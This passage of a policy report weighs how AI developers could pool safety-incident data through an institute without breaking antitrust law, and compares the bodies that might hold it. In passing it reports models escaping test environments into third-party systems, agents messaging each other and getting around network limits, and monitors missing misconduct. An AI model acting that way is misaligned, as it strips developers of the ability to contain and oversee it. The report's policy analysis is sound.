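In explaining the settlement, the Justice Department said an information exchange is more likely to harm competition when the information is commercially sensitive, detailed, recent and reliable, and customers cannot get it. A good safety pool's warnings would also have to be recent, detailed enough for engineers to act on and reliable enough to believe, and the institute would have to withhold some of them from the public because they could help attackers. The pool's defence would therefore rest mainly on leaving out commercially sensitive information.

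The department warned that a trusted intermediary can increase the danger of collusion by auditing the data, because competitors then know that nobody is cheating. This matters when companies want to check that their rivals are keeping prices up or production down, but reliable advice on isolating a test machine wouldn't help a cartel.

Another of the department's concerns is that companies have less reason to invest in inventing an efficient production method if competitors can quickly copy it. This applies more directly to AI, where a developer that has spent heavily on a better monitor might regret the investment if an institute gave the design to everyone. The institute could reduce this problem by describing only the fault and a basic repair, and letting each company keep its best engineering to itself.

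The settlement also sets numerical limits on Agri Stats' remaining reports. The limits on contributors and shares apply only to reports that cover at least half of US sales of a type of meat. The limits on the age of the data apply to every report except those that show a company its own figures.

| | Former safety zone | Proposed Agri Stats settlement | The five developers above |
|---|---|---|---|
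| Contributors | At least 5 | At least 3 | 5, which meets both |
| Largest share | 25% | 70% | 35%, which meets only the settlement's limit |
| Age of data | Over 3 months | 45 days on average, and 90 days for production decisions | An annual trend could meet both, but an urgent warning would meet neither |
| Identity of contributors | Readers cannot identify anyone's data | No lists of contributors, no rankings and few individual figures | Depends on the report |

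The settlement binds only Agri Stats, so other companies cannot treat its limits as a new safety zone. The 70% limit is also looser than it looks, because the settlement bans sales reports except for some more general price reports that anyone can buy. It also requires Agri Stats to sell its other reports to outsiders and accept a court-appointed monitor. An institute could adopt some of these terms. It should publish whatever would not help attackers, avoid ranking developers, and let an outside lawyer check its notices before release.

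Meetings would need more care than notices. Airline safety staff talk privately at InfoShare, and an AI version would bring together people who know when their companies' next models will launch. The institute should set the agenda, keep a record and have a lawyer present.

### Agreeing to delay a model

A developer that delays its own model after reading a warning has made an ordinary business decision. Five developers could legally do the same if each decided independently. If they agree to wait together, their agreement restricts output, which courts often treat as severely as price fixing.

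If an institute had warned all developers in July 2026 about faulty test environments, and each had suspended its cybersecurity tests, that would have been lawful. The institute could also have lawfully published conditions that it thought a safe test should meet. But if the developers had promised each other not to resume testing or launch a model before September, a customer could have accused them of agreeing to slow down competition.

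A safety motive would not necessarily protect developers from antitrust liability. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the ban made anyone safer. It held that courts applying the rule of reason assess effects on competition, and that an industry cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers that defended an agreed delay by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

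Developers could try to argue instead that the delay made their products better. Some antitrust specialists think the existing rules could allow a narrow agreement of this kind, but relying on that view would be risky. Pooling safety data does not require such an agreement, because developers can learn why a safeguard failed without promising each other anything about what they will do next.

### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

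A bill in Congress would protect both safety exchanges and coordinated delays. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it in the Senate on 23 July 2026 as S. 5105, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides in the House as H.R. 9914. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six kinds of risk that companies could work on together:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, where it seriously threatens national security
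- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

These categories would cover most of the summer's incidents, because a model that escapes its test environment has reduced its developer's ability to contain it. They would also cover a failed safeguard against biological misuse. They would probably not cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm or helps with ordinary fraud, so an institute that pooled records of those incidents would still have to rely on the rule of reason.

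Under the bill, companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, but only after giving the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The bill sets no waiting period and does not require the department's approval.

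To use the exemption in court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk, though "exclusively" allows for insubstantial other purposes. Companies that received information would also need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes, which in practice might mean keeping it from the staff who plan products and set prices. Even if a company met these conditions, the attorney general could ask a court to stop its conduct, but would have to show that the conduct was likely to increase the risks overall.

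The bill's protection for exchanging information does not cover price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts, or sharing prices or costs. The sponsors modelled the bill on the 2015 cybersecurity act, which lets private companies exchange cyber threat indicators without breaking antitrust law. But that act also excludes customer lists and information about future competitive planning, and the new bill does not. A launch date is this kind of planning information. A company would still have to prove that it shared the date only to reduce a risk, but Congress should apply the 2015 act's exclusion to exchanges that do not involve an agreed delay.

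#### The June version

Latta had already tried to attach a similar exemption to another bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June, differs from the July bill in three ways that would matter to a developer.

| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a delay | To the attorney general and the FTC | To the head of the Antitrust Division |
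| What it protects in a delay | Sharing information to coordinate a strategy | Coordinating and making agreements |
| How a company could lose protection | Either agency determines that it acted in bad faith or unreasonably harmed competition | It fails to prove its case, or the attorney general shows in court that its conduct would increase the risks |

The June version would have given developers little certainty, because an official could have decided that the exemption did not apply after a company had already shared a report in good faith. That would have been especially worrying in a year when the government was quarrelling with Anthropic. The July bill leaves the decision to a judge, which is much better for developers. But it also more clearly protects agreements to slow down, which makes it more controversial.

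#### Would it cover an exchange through an institute?

The sponsors of a bipartisan US bill intended sharing through a government institute to remove the antitrust risk. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists the US center among the bodies through which companies could share information, along with the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and the Frontier Model Forum.

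The bill mentions none of these bodies. It protects "2 or more non-Federal entities" that provide or exchange information, and the US center is a federal entity. A court would probably still protect the developers, because the bill does not require companies to exchange information directly rather than through a third party. The center would need no exemption, since the Sherman Act does not apply to it.

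The UK institute's position is less certain. The bill uses the 2015 act's definition of a non-federal entity, which excludes foreign governments. American developers could again argue that they were exchanging information with each other and that the UK institute only passed it along. But the sponsors' list includes no foreign bodies, so a cautious lawyer might hesitate to rely on that argument.

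Courts give more weight to a law's text than to a press release, and the sponsors' own summaries are not always precise. For example, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, states that companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires this only for delays and other limits. Congress could settle the question by adding that companies may exchange information "directly or through an intermediary, including a government body".

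Even then, the bill would solve only the antitrust problem. It protects notices of a delay, but not the safety data, from public records requests.

#### Its chances

The bill has support from both parties, and Google endorsed it. Its co-sponsors include Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who drafted the Great American AI Act. Ten days before the bill was introduced, Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 13 July 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Like H.R. 9363, the antitrust bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

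The part about delays has become a political problem. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked Congress whether rival developers might break the law by slowing down together. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would benefit companies that are already ahead. But it applies much less to warnings about faults, particularly if smaller developers receive them too. If the two parts cannot pass together, Congress should pass the one on exchanging information.

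### Do developers need an exemption?

Supporters of the bill argue that companies will not share enough without it. Just Security points out that a statement from the federal agencies would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. In cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the FTC announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, yet enough doubt remained that Congress passed the 2015 act 20 months later. Just Security concedes that the act may have changed little about what was legal, but argues that it made the law far clearer.

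Others think existing law is good enough. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust specialists about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a "long history" of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

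The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so this is a collection of views rather than a proper survey. But it asked about slowdowns, which are much harder to defend than warnings. Specialists who see no need for an exemption for slowdowns would be unlikely to demand one for a notice about test environments.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Most exchanges of safety data are probably lawful, but defending an antitrust suit is expensive even for a company that wins, and one that loses can owe three times the plaintiff's losses. However, Just Security gives no example of anyone suing an AI developer for sharing safety data, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have exchanged some since 2025. Perhaps the best argument for the bill is that legal protection would take away companies' "excuse for staying silent", as Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy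 group Encode AI put it.

#### Routes that suit a standing pool

Just Security's complaints about slow procedures mostly concern a researcher who finds a problem and wants to call a competitor the same day. An institute could use those procedures because it would spend months setting up a data pool anyway.

An AI institute could begin by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2014 the department reviewed TruSTAR, a platform on which companies would anonymously share reports of cyber incidents and ways to deal with them, and said it did not intend to challenge the platform. A similar letter for the institute could cover its rules, standard notices and meetings. The letter would not stop a private lawsuit, but it would be useful evidence.

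Felstead proposes that the agencies also issue new guidelines with explicit safe harbours for safety research. He suggests two changes to the law as well. One is an AI exemption modelled on the 2015 act. Schiff and Banks introduced a similar bill four months after his article. The other would expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Under the current act, companies that notify the government of their venture are liable only for a plaintiff's actual losses, not triple that amount.

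That act already covers collecting and exchanging research information, so a pool might qualify without any amendment. Just Security objects that notification requires a formal contract, which rarely suits fast-moving research, but developers would sign formal contracts with an institute anyway. The act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow these for a limited time if they addressed a specific danger, but a safety pool does not need that change.

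Two other legal routes are less promising. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence when they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement for national defence, but using it would bring them under closer government direction. Courts sometimes infer immunity when antitrust law clearly conflicts with a system of regulation, but neither institute regulates AI developers.

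If the US center ran the pool, a business review and notification under the research act would probably be enough to start with. The developers would still face a risk of private lawsuits, but it would be small if the center kept commercial information out of its notices.

### Britain and the European Union

An American exemption would not protect developers in London or Brussels. Britain's Competition Act 1998 and Article 101 of the EU's main treaty both prohibit agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition. They also apply to exchanges through a third party.

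Receiving information is riskier under these rules than in the United States. If a company learns a rival's plans and stays in the market, European courts presume that it will take them into account unless it proves otherwise. If the UK institute carelessly sent OpenAI a report that revealed Google's launch date, OpenAI could have a legal problem even though it hadn't asked for the information. OpenAI would be sensible to object in writing and keep the report away from its product staff. The law would probably not cover the institute itself, because the institute carries out a public task and sells nothing.

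The British and European rules make more allowance for an agreement's benefits. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gains, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. A shared repair for a dangerous fault fits these conditions well, but a long, industry-wide delay would be much harder to defend.

The EU also has an automatic exemption for joint research, which Felstead cites as evidence that regulators see the value of cooperation. But competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, which would probably exclude a pool of the leading developers. Merely exchanging incident reports also might not count as joint research.

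Britain could offer companies some certainty without a new law. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority invited companies planning joint environmental projects to discuss them informally, and said it did not expect to fine companies that did so and followed its advice. The UK institute could ask the authority to make the same offer for AI safety.

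## Which other bodies could hold the pooled data?

Several other bodies already receive reports about AI failures, and people proposed more in 2026. None collects reports of near misses from all the leading developers and sends combined lessons back to them. Developers can choose whether to join the more independent bodies, so membership is patchy. Every large developer must report to some of the other bodies, but those can also get developers fined.

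### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum already does part of the job. It is a non-profit that the industry set up in July 2023, and its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At first it passed on lessons that members had already published, for example by alerting researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had described. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share private information too. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three subjects:

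- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures by February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. But the update contains no figures and no example of a company that fixed a fault because a rival reported it, so it is hard to judge how much members share.

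The summer of 2026 was a good test of the Forum, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all belong to it. OpenAI heard about the open internet connection from Irregular, about five days after Anthropic found its first break-ins, which suggests that nobody had warned OpenAI through the Forum. One reason may be that the agreement's categories don't clearly cover an open connection, which is a fault in a test rather than in a model, and is neither a threat nor a capability. A lawyer could probably stretch one of the categories to cover it, but not quickly. The agreement also made no provision for Irregular, the company that had to repair the fault.

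No White House official can order the Forum to drop a warning. But the industry supports the Forum, and its members are the companies whose failures it would study. The aviation programme's board also had seats for the FAA, NASA and the unions. The Forum promises confidentiality in its announcements but does not mention analysts who remove names and combine the records. If members learn directly from each other, they face the antitrust worries that an intermediary should reduce. Journalists cannot use freedom of information law to get a private body's files, though plaintiffs could still demand them in a lawsuit.

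Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, is not a member of the Forum, and Just Security points out that the Forum has no start-ups or smaller companies as members either. In February the Forum was planning to trial sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that strengthening current channels, including the Forum's and developers' links with the US center, would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he is not neutral, but the history of ASIAS supports him on how slowly trust grows. He also asked for clear rules on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to an agency. Evidently, the Forum's members are unsure what happens to the reports they already give the government.

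Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they intend to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are modelling it on FINRA, the industry body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A standards body could help a data pool by defining what counts as a near miss. But if it disciplined its members as FINRA does, they would have good reason not to report near misses to it.

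### MITRE's AI incident scheme

MITRE already runs a sharing scheme for AI incidents, separate from its aviation work. It grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Anyone can report an incident on a public website. MITRE says it then considers the sender's organisation for membership, and that members receive anonymised data on real incidents.

According to MITRE (2024), a report can describe the AI components involved, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The scheme uses STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyberattacks, so security teams can load the data into tools they already have. SecurityWeek describes the records that MITRE distributes as "sanitized and technically focused". A fixed format probably helps with anonymity because it leaves less room for remarks that identify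 a company, but it also leaves less room for an engineer to explain why a monitor failed.

The scheme covers AI systems in operation, whereas the failures of summer 2026 happened in tests. It is also designed for attacks, and nobody attacked Anthropic when Claude went outside its exercise. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) still described ATLAS in May 2026 as a knowledge base about adversaries.

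ExecutiveBiz lists 16 organisations that worked with MITRE on the wider project, including Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and the security firm CrowdStrike. Microsoft is the only one that belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The list covers project partners, not members of the scheme, so other developers may take part. But most of the 16 use AI or defend computer systems, so they would naturally design a scheme for those purposes.

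Of the existing bodies, MITRE is the most independent of both the developers and their regulators. It would need a category for failures without an attacker, rules for unreleased models, and signed agreements with the main developers to hold the pooled data. Making these changes would take much less work than creating a new body.

### The July 2026 coordination group

In mid-July 2026 the White House announced a group that links AI developers with companies that run essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. It fulfils the part of President Trump's June order that called for a clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities. Members tell each other about the flaws that advanced AI has found in their software to avoid duplicating work, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the national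 cyber director, said that the group included developers of open-source models but did not say which developers had joined.

This design makes sense for software flaws because the hospital that has to install a patch belongs to the same group as the developer whose model found the flaw. The 2015 cybersecurity act also protects information about such flaws, at least until the act expires on 11 December.

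Most safety data falls outside the group's remit. The group could have dealt with the flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents exploited during the July intrusion, but it has no obvious role when a monitor misses a model's misconduct or when a model wrongly concludes that a real company is fictional. Cairncross's office and the National Security Agency also helped set up the group, so a developer that would not send a frank account of its mistakes to the US center has no reason to send one to the group.

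The administration's AI Action Plan called for a similar body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banking and other industries already use such centres to warn each other about cyberattacks. ML Strategies says the planned one would link the US center with the national cyber director's office so that critical industries can share intelligence about AI-related threats. It would have much the same strengths and gaps as the July group.

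### Bodies that receive compulsory reports

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require incident reports. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, they will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the EU's AI Act, they go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

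| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the law | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Generally over 10^25 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay", and between 2 and 15 days under the code of practice |
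| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Anonymised summaries | Every year from 2027 | Every year from 2028 | The reporting article requires none |

New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The original version defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act uses California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. The legislature also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's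 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

#### What counts as an incident

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and California's definition is much the same:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this results in death or injury
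- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Only deception by a model can count before anyone has been harmed, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Ordinary near misses therefore fall far below the threshold. For example, a faulty test that lets a model into a third party's database would not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer. OpenAI's agents, which left each other messages and got around network limits, come closer to qualifying, but whether they made a catastrophe materially more likely is open to dispute.

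The reports would not be much use to engineers either. New York requires each report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An official could use this to decide whether to investigate, but it lacks the detail another developer would need to repair a monitor.

Large developers in New York must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could be more informative, because developers often run their most capable models internally before releasing them. The office must restrict the summaries to authorised staff, but it can pass them to other government bodies.

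#### Who else reads the reports

Both states exempt the reports from public records requests, but neither bars sharing them with enforcers. New York's office may send incident reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. In November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a new unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California's office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government.

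Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A developer would then not have to explain the same incident to several states separately, and states might notice a pattern. However, more people who can act against the developer would also see the report.

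California's first anonymised summary, due in 2027, will be the closest thing to pooled findings that any of these laws has produced. It may be short, because the threshold is so high that the office might have received only one or two reports, and readers who follow the news could probably name the companies. New York's office must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, which may exclude the details other developers need most. An annual report would also come far too late to deliver a warning like July's.

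*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, gives government the means to check them, and produces evidence for future policy. This purpose differs from a pool's, and annual totals can serve it even if they don't help engineers.

Neither state office has much of a technical record yet. New York's office announced its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). California's office mostly deals with earthquakes, fires and floods, though one contributor to the *Trust but Verify* report has since joined it.

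#### The EU AI Office

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to the company.

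The EU also covers more companies, because its threshold for training compute is a tenth of the American states' (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Under the five-day rule, developers might have reported some of the summer's break-ins, if they had accepted that a model's intrusion into somebody else's system was a serious breach under the code. But the AI Office enforces the act and the Commission can fine developers, so developers are likely to report only what the law requires.

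The White House has also begun to ask for reports. On 14 October, the CyberEyeQ Newsletter summarised the White House's position as a demand that AI companies report incidents "immediately".

A voluntary pool would still be useful. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as one-way, from industry to the authorities, after something has gone wrong. Sharing is voluntary and can happen earlier. For example, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggests that a developer might brief officials on preliminary results from its own attack tests.

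### A fusion center and a clearinghouse

Two proposals from 2026 describe bodies that sound like intermediaries. American police and intelligence agencies use "fusion centers" to combine what each knows about a threat, and Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for one devoted to AI. She describes the government's removal of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June as a "pickup game", in which officials and the company made up rules as they went along without an agreed set of facts. She expects the next such crisis to concern biology, where government and industry have no established channel and much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified.

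Other organisations want something similar. According to Hersman, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with developers.

A fusion center would be valuable if a hostile state were using the same method against every company's model. Officials could recognise the group responsible, and developers could say which safeguards had stopped it. The center's work would overlap with a safety pool's on safeguards against weapons. But it would exist to bring developers closer to security agencies, and contributors to a safety pool want some distance from those agencies. Few companies would choose the center to hold a report of an internal mistake, such as an engineer dismissing an alarm.

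The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to developers. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to fund the audits. Developers can now choose their outside evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be hired again may be lenient.

The clearinghouse would be an intermediary between a developer and its auditor, not between rival developers. It might notice that several audits had found the same fault, if its rules allowed it to compare them. But near misses would be hard to collect, because developers would come to it to be judged.

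A pool would still benefit from the Federation's idea of a fee that pays for the work without letting the payer choose who does it. The Federation also warns that Supreme Court decisions such as *Slaughter* have weakened the independence of federal agencies. If that is right, Congress could not solve the US center's problems just by creating another nominally independent agency, and the records would be safer with a body outside the government.

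### Splitting the work, as aviation does

In aviation, the FAA pays for the programme, MITRE holds the records, and people from across the industry help choose the studies. An AI institute could take the FAA's place as sponsor and supply technical expertise, while a separate non-profit or FFRDC held the data. One advantage the institute would have over the FAA is that it does not regulate the contributors.

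If this arrangement had existed in July 2026, Anthropic would have sent the non-profit an anonymous report of its first break-ins. The non-profit could have told every contributor, and Irregular, that same day to check for open internet connections. It would have then asked the other developers to search their logs. By comparing the results, its analysts might have noticed that some models stopped when they saw signs of a real target, while others carried on.

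At that point the non-profit would have needed the institute. It could have described the situation without naming anyone, and the institute could have built a similar test, run several companies' models through it and sent back the results. The non-profit would not have had to share any developer's report with the institute or get copies of unreleased models itself.

Some questions require an expert to read the raw records. Institute staff could work at the non-profit for a few months under its confidentiality rules and leave the records there when they returned to the institute. A board with members from the developers, the institute, testing companies and universities could approve longer studies. Urgent warnings should not need the board's approval, because a developer could then delay a warning that embarrassed it.

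MITRE is the obvious American candidate because NIST, the US center's parent agency, chose it to run the cybersecurity FFRDC that NIST established in 2014. Britain has no legal category equivalent to an FFRDC. The UK institute would need a charity or non-profit company, with a contract that prevented it from working for developers or regulators.

#### What the split would fix

The government would no longer hold the records. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private group's federally funded research data were not agency records because the agency had never obtained them. The pool's agreements should therefore leave ownership with the developers and give the government no right to copies. FOIA also covers records that a contractor manages for an agency. Britain's Freedom of Information Act similarly covers information that somebody else holds for a public authority,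 so a British non-profit would have to hold the records for the developers, not the ministry.

The split would also make it somewhat harder for officials to get records they could use against a developer. An export-control official in the Commerce Department would have to request a file from an outside organisation instead of a colleague, and the agreements could require that organisation to tell the developer about the request unless the law forbade it. The White House could still remove the US center's director in four days or stop the center's reports, but neither step would give it the records or automatically stop the non-profit's warnings.

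If another body held the data, the UK institute would gain mainly in security and neutrality. The records would be on different systems from the AI agents the institute tests, and further from Britain's intelligence services. The institute could also report its own failed tests to the pool like any other contributor.

The two institutes could jointly sponsor a non-profit. If the non-profit kept American developers' records in the United States and sent the UK institute only the finished lessons drawn from them, the White House would have less reason to object than it had to early testing in London. It might still object if a lesson described an unfixed flaw.

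#### What it would leave unsolved

Moving the records to the non-profit would not increase the number of large developers. With five or six large contributors, rivals could still guess who had reported an unusual failure, so the non-profit would still have to publish lessons instead of statistics. It might recruit Meta or SpaceXAI more easily than a government office could, but two more companies would not make the source of a report much harder to guess.

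Government funding would remain a weakness. A government that disliked a warning could not easily stop it, but it could decline to renew the contract. Airlines trust MITRE even though the FAA funds it, but the US center has a much smaller budget than the FAA, and its patron has been quicker to interfere. It would help to provide several years of funding in advance and to add a fee from developers, on the Federation's model, provided that no company paid so much that the body would close if that company left.

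Some of the legal gaps would remain if a non-profit held the data, because plaintiffs, prosecutors and congressional committees could subpoena the non-profit as well as the developer. The confidentiality clause that Congress is considering in H.R. 9363 covers information that a company gives to the US center's director, so it might not cover a report sent to a non-profit. Congress should extend the clause to any intermediary the director designates, and add the protection from discovery that the bill lacks.

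Unlike the US center, a private non-profit that passed launch dates between rivals could be a defendant alongside them in an antitrust case. But it would fit the Schiff and Banks bill better, because that bill protects exchanges among "non-Federal entities".

The non-profit would also have to compete with frontier developers to hire people who understand their models, though institutes could lend it some staff. It would hold details of several developers' weakest safeguards in one place, which would make it a target for foreign spies. Leaving the raw transcripts with the developers would limit the damage from a break-in but slow the analysis.

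### The candidates compared

| Body | Independence | Legal protection | Technical ability | Contributors | Do lessons reach those who can act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center | Weak, because the White House directs much of its work | Fair against records requests, poor in lawsuits | Strong staff, small budget | Agreements with five developers, not Meta | Mostly one developer at a time |
| UK institute | Better, but part of a ministry and dependent on American access | Fair against records requests, poor in lawsuits | Strongest | Four announced partners | Yes, often through public reports |
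| Frontier Model Forum | Free of government, close to its members | Private files, but open to lawsuits | Members' own experts | Six developers | Only members |
| MITRE's AI scheme | Strong | Private files, but open to lawsuits | Strong on attacks, less tested on model behaviour | Anyone may report, but few frontier developers among its project partners | Members, mainly for defence against attackers |
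| July 2026 group | Weak | Good for software flaws while the 2015 act lasts | Strong on software | Unnamed developers and service operators | Yes, for software flaws |
| California and New York | Regulators | Exempt from records requests, open to enforcers | Unproven | Every developer the laws cover | Annual summaries |
| EU AI Office | Regulator | Trade secrets protected, fines possible | Specialist staff who also enforce the law | Every developer the act covers | No duty to inform rivals |
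| Fusion center (proposed) | Close to security agencies by design | Depends on the law creating it | Strong on hostile actors | Developers and agencies | Yes, for threats |
| Evaluation clearinghouse (proposed) | Neutral in choosing auditors, but federal | Depends on the law creating it | Accredited auditors | Companies that opt in | Not its main purpose |
| Split design (proposed) | Strong if the funding is secure | Outside government files, but open to lawsuits | Good if the institute lends staff | The same few developers | Yes, including testing companies |
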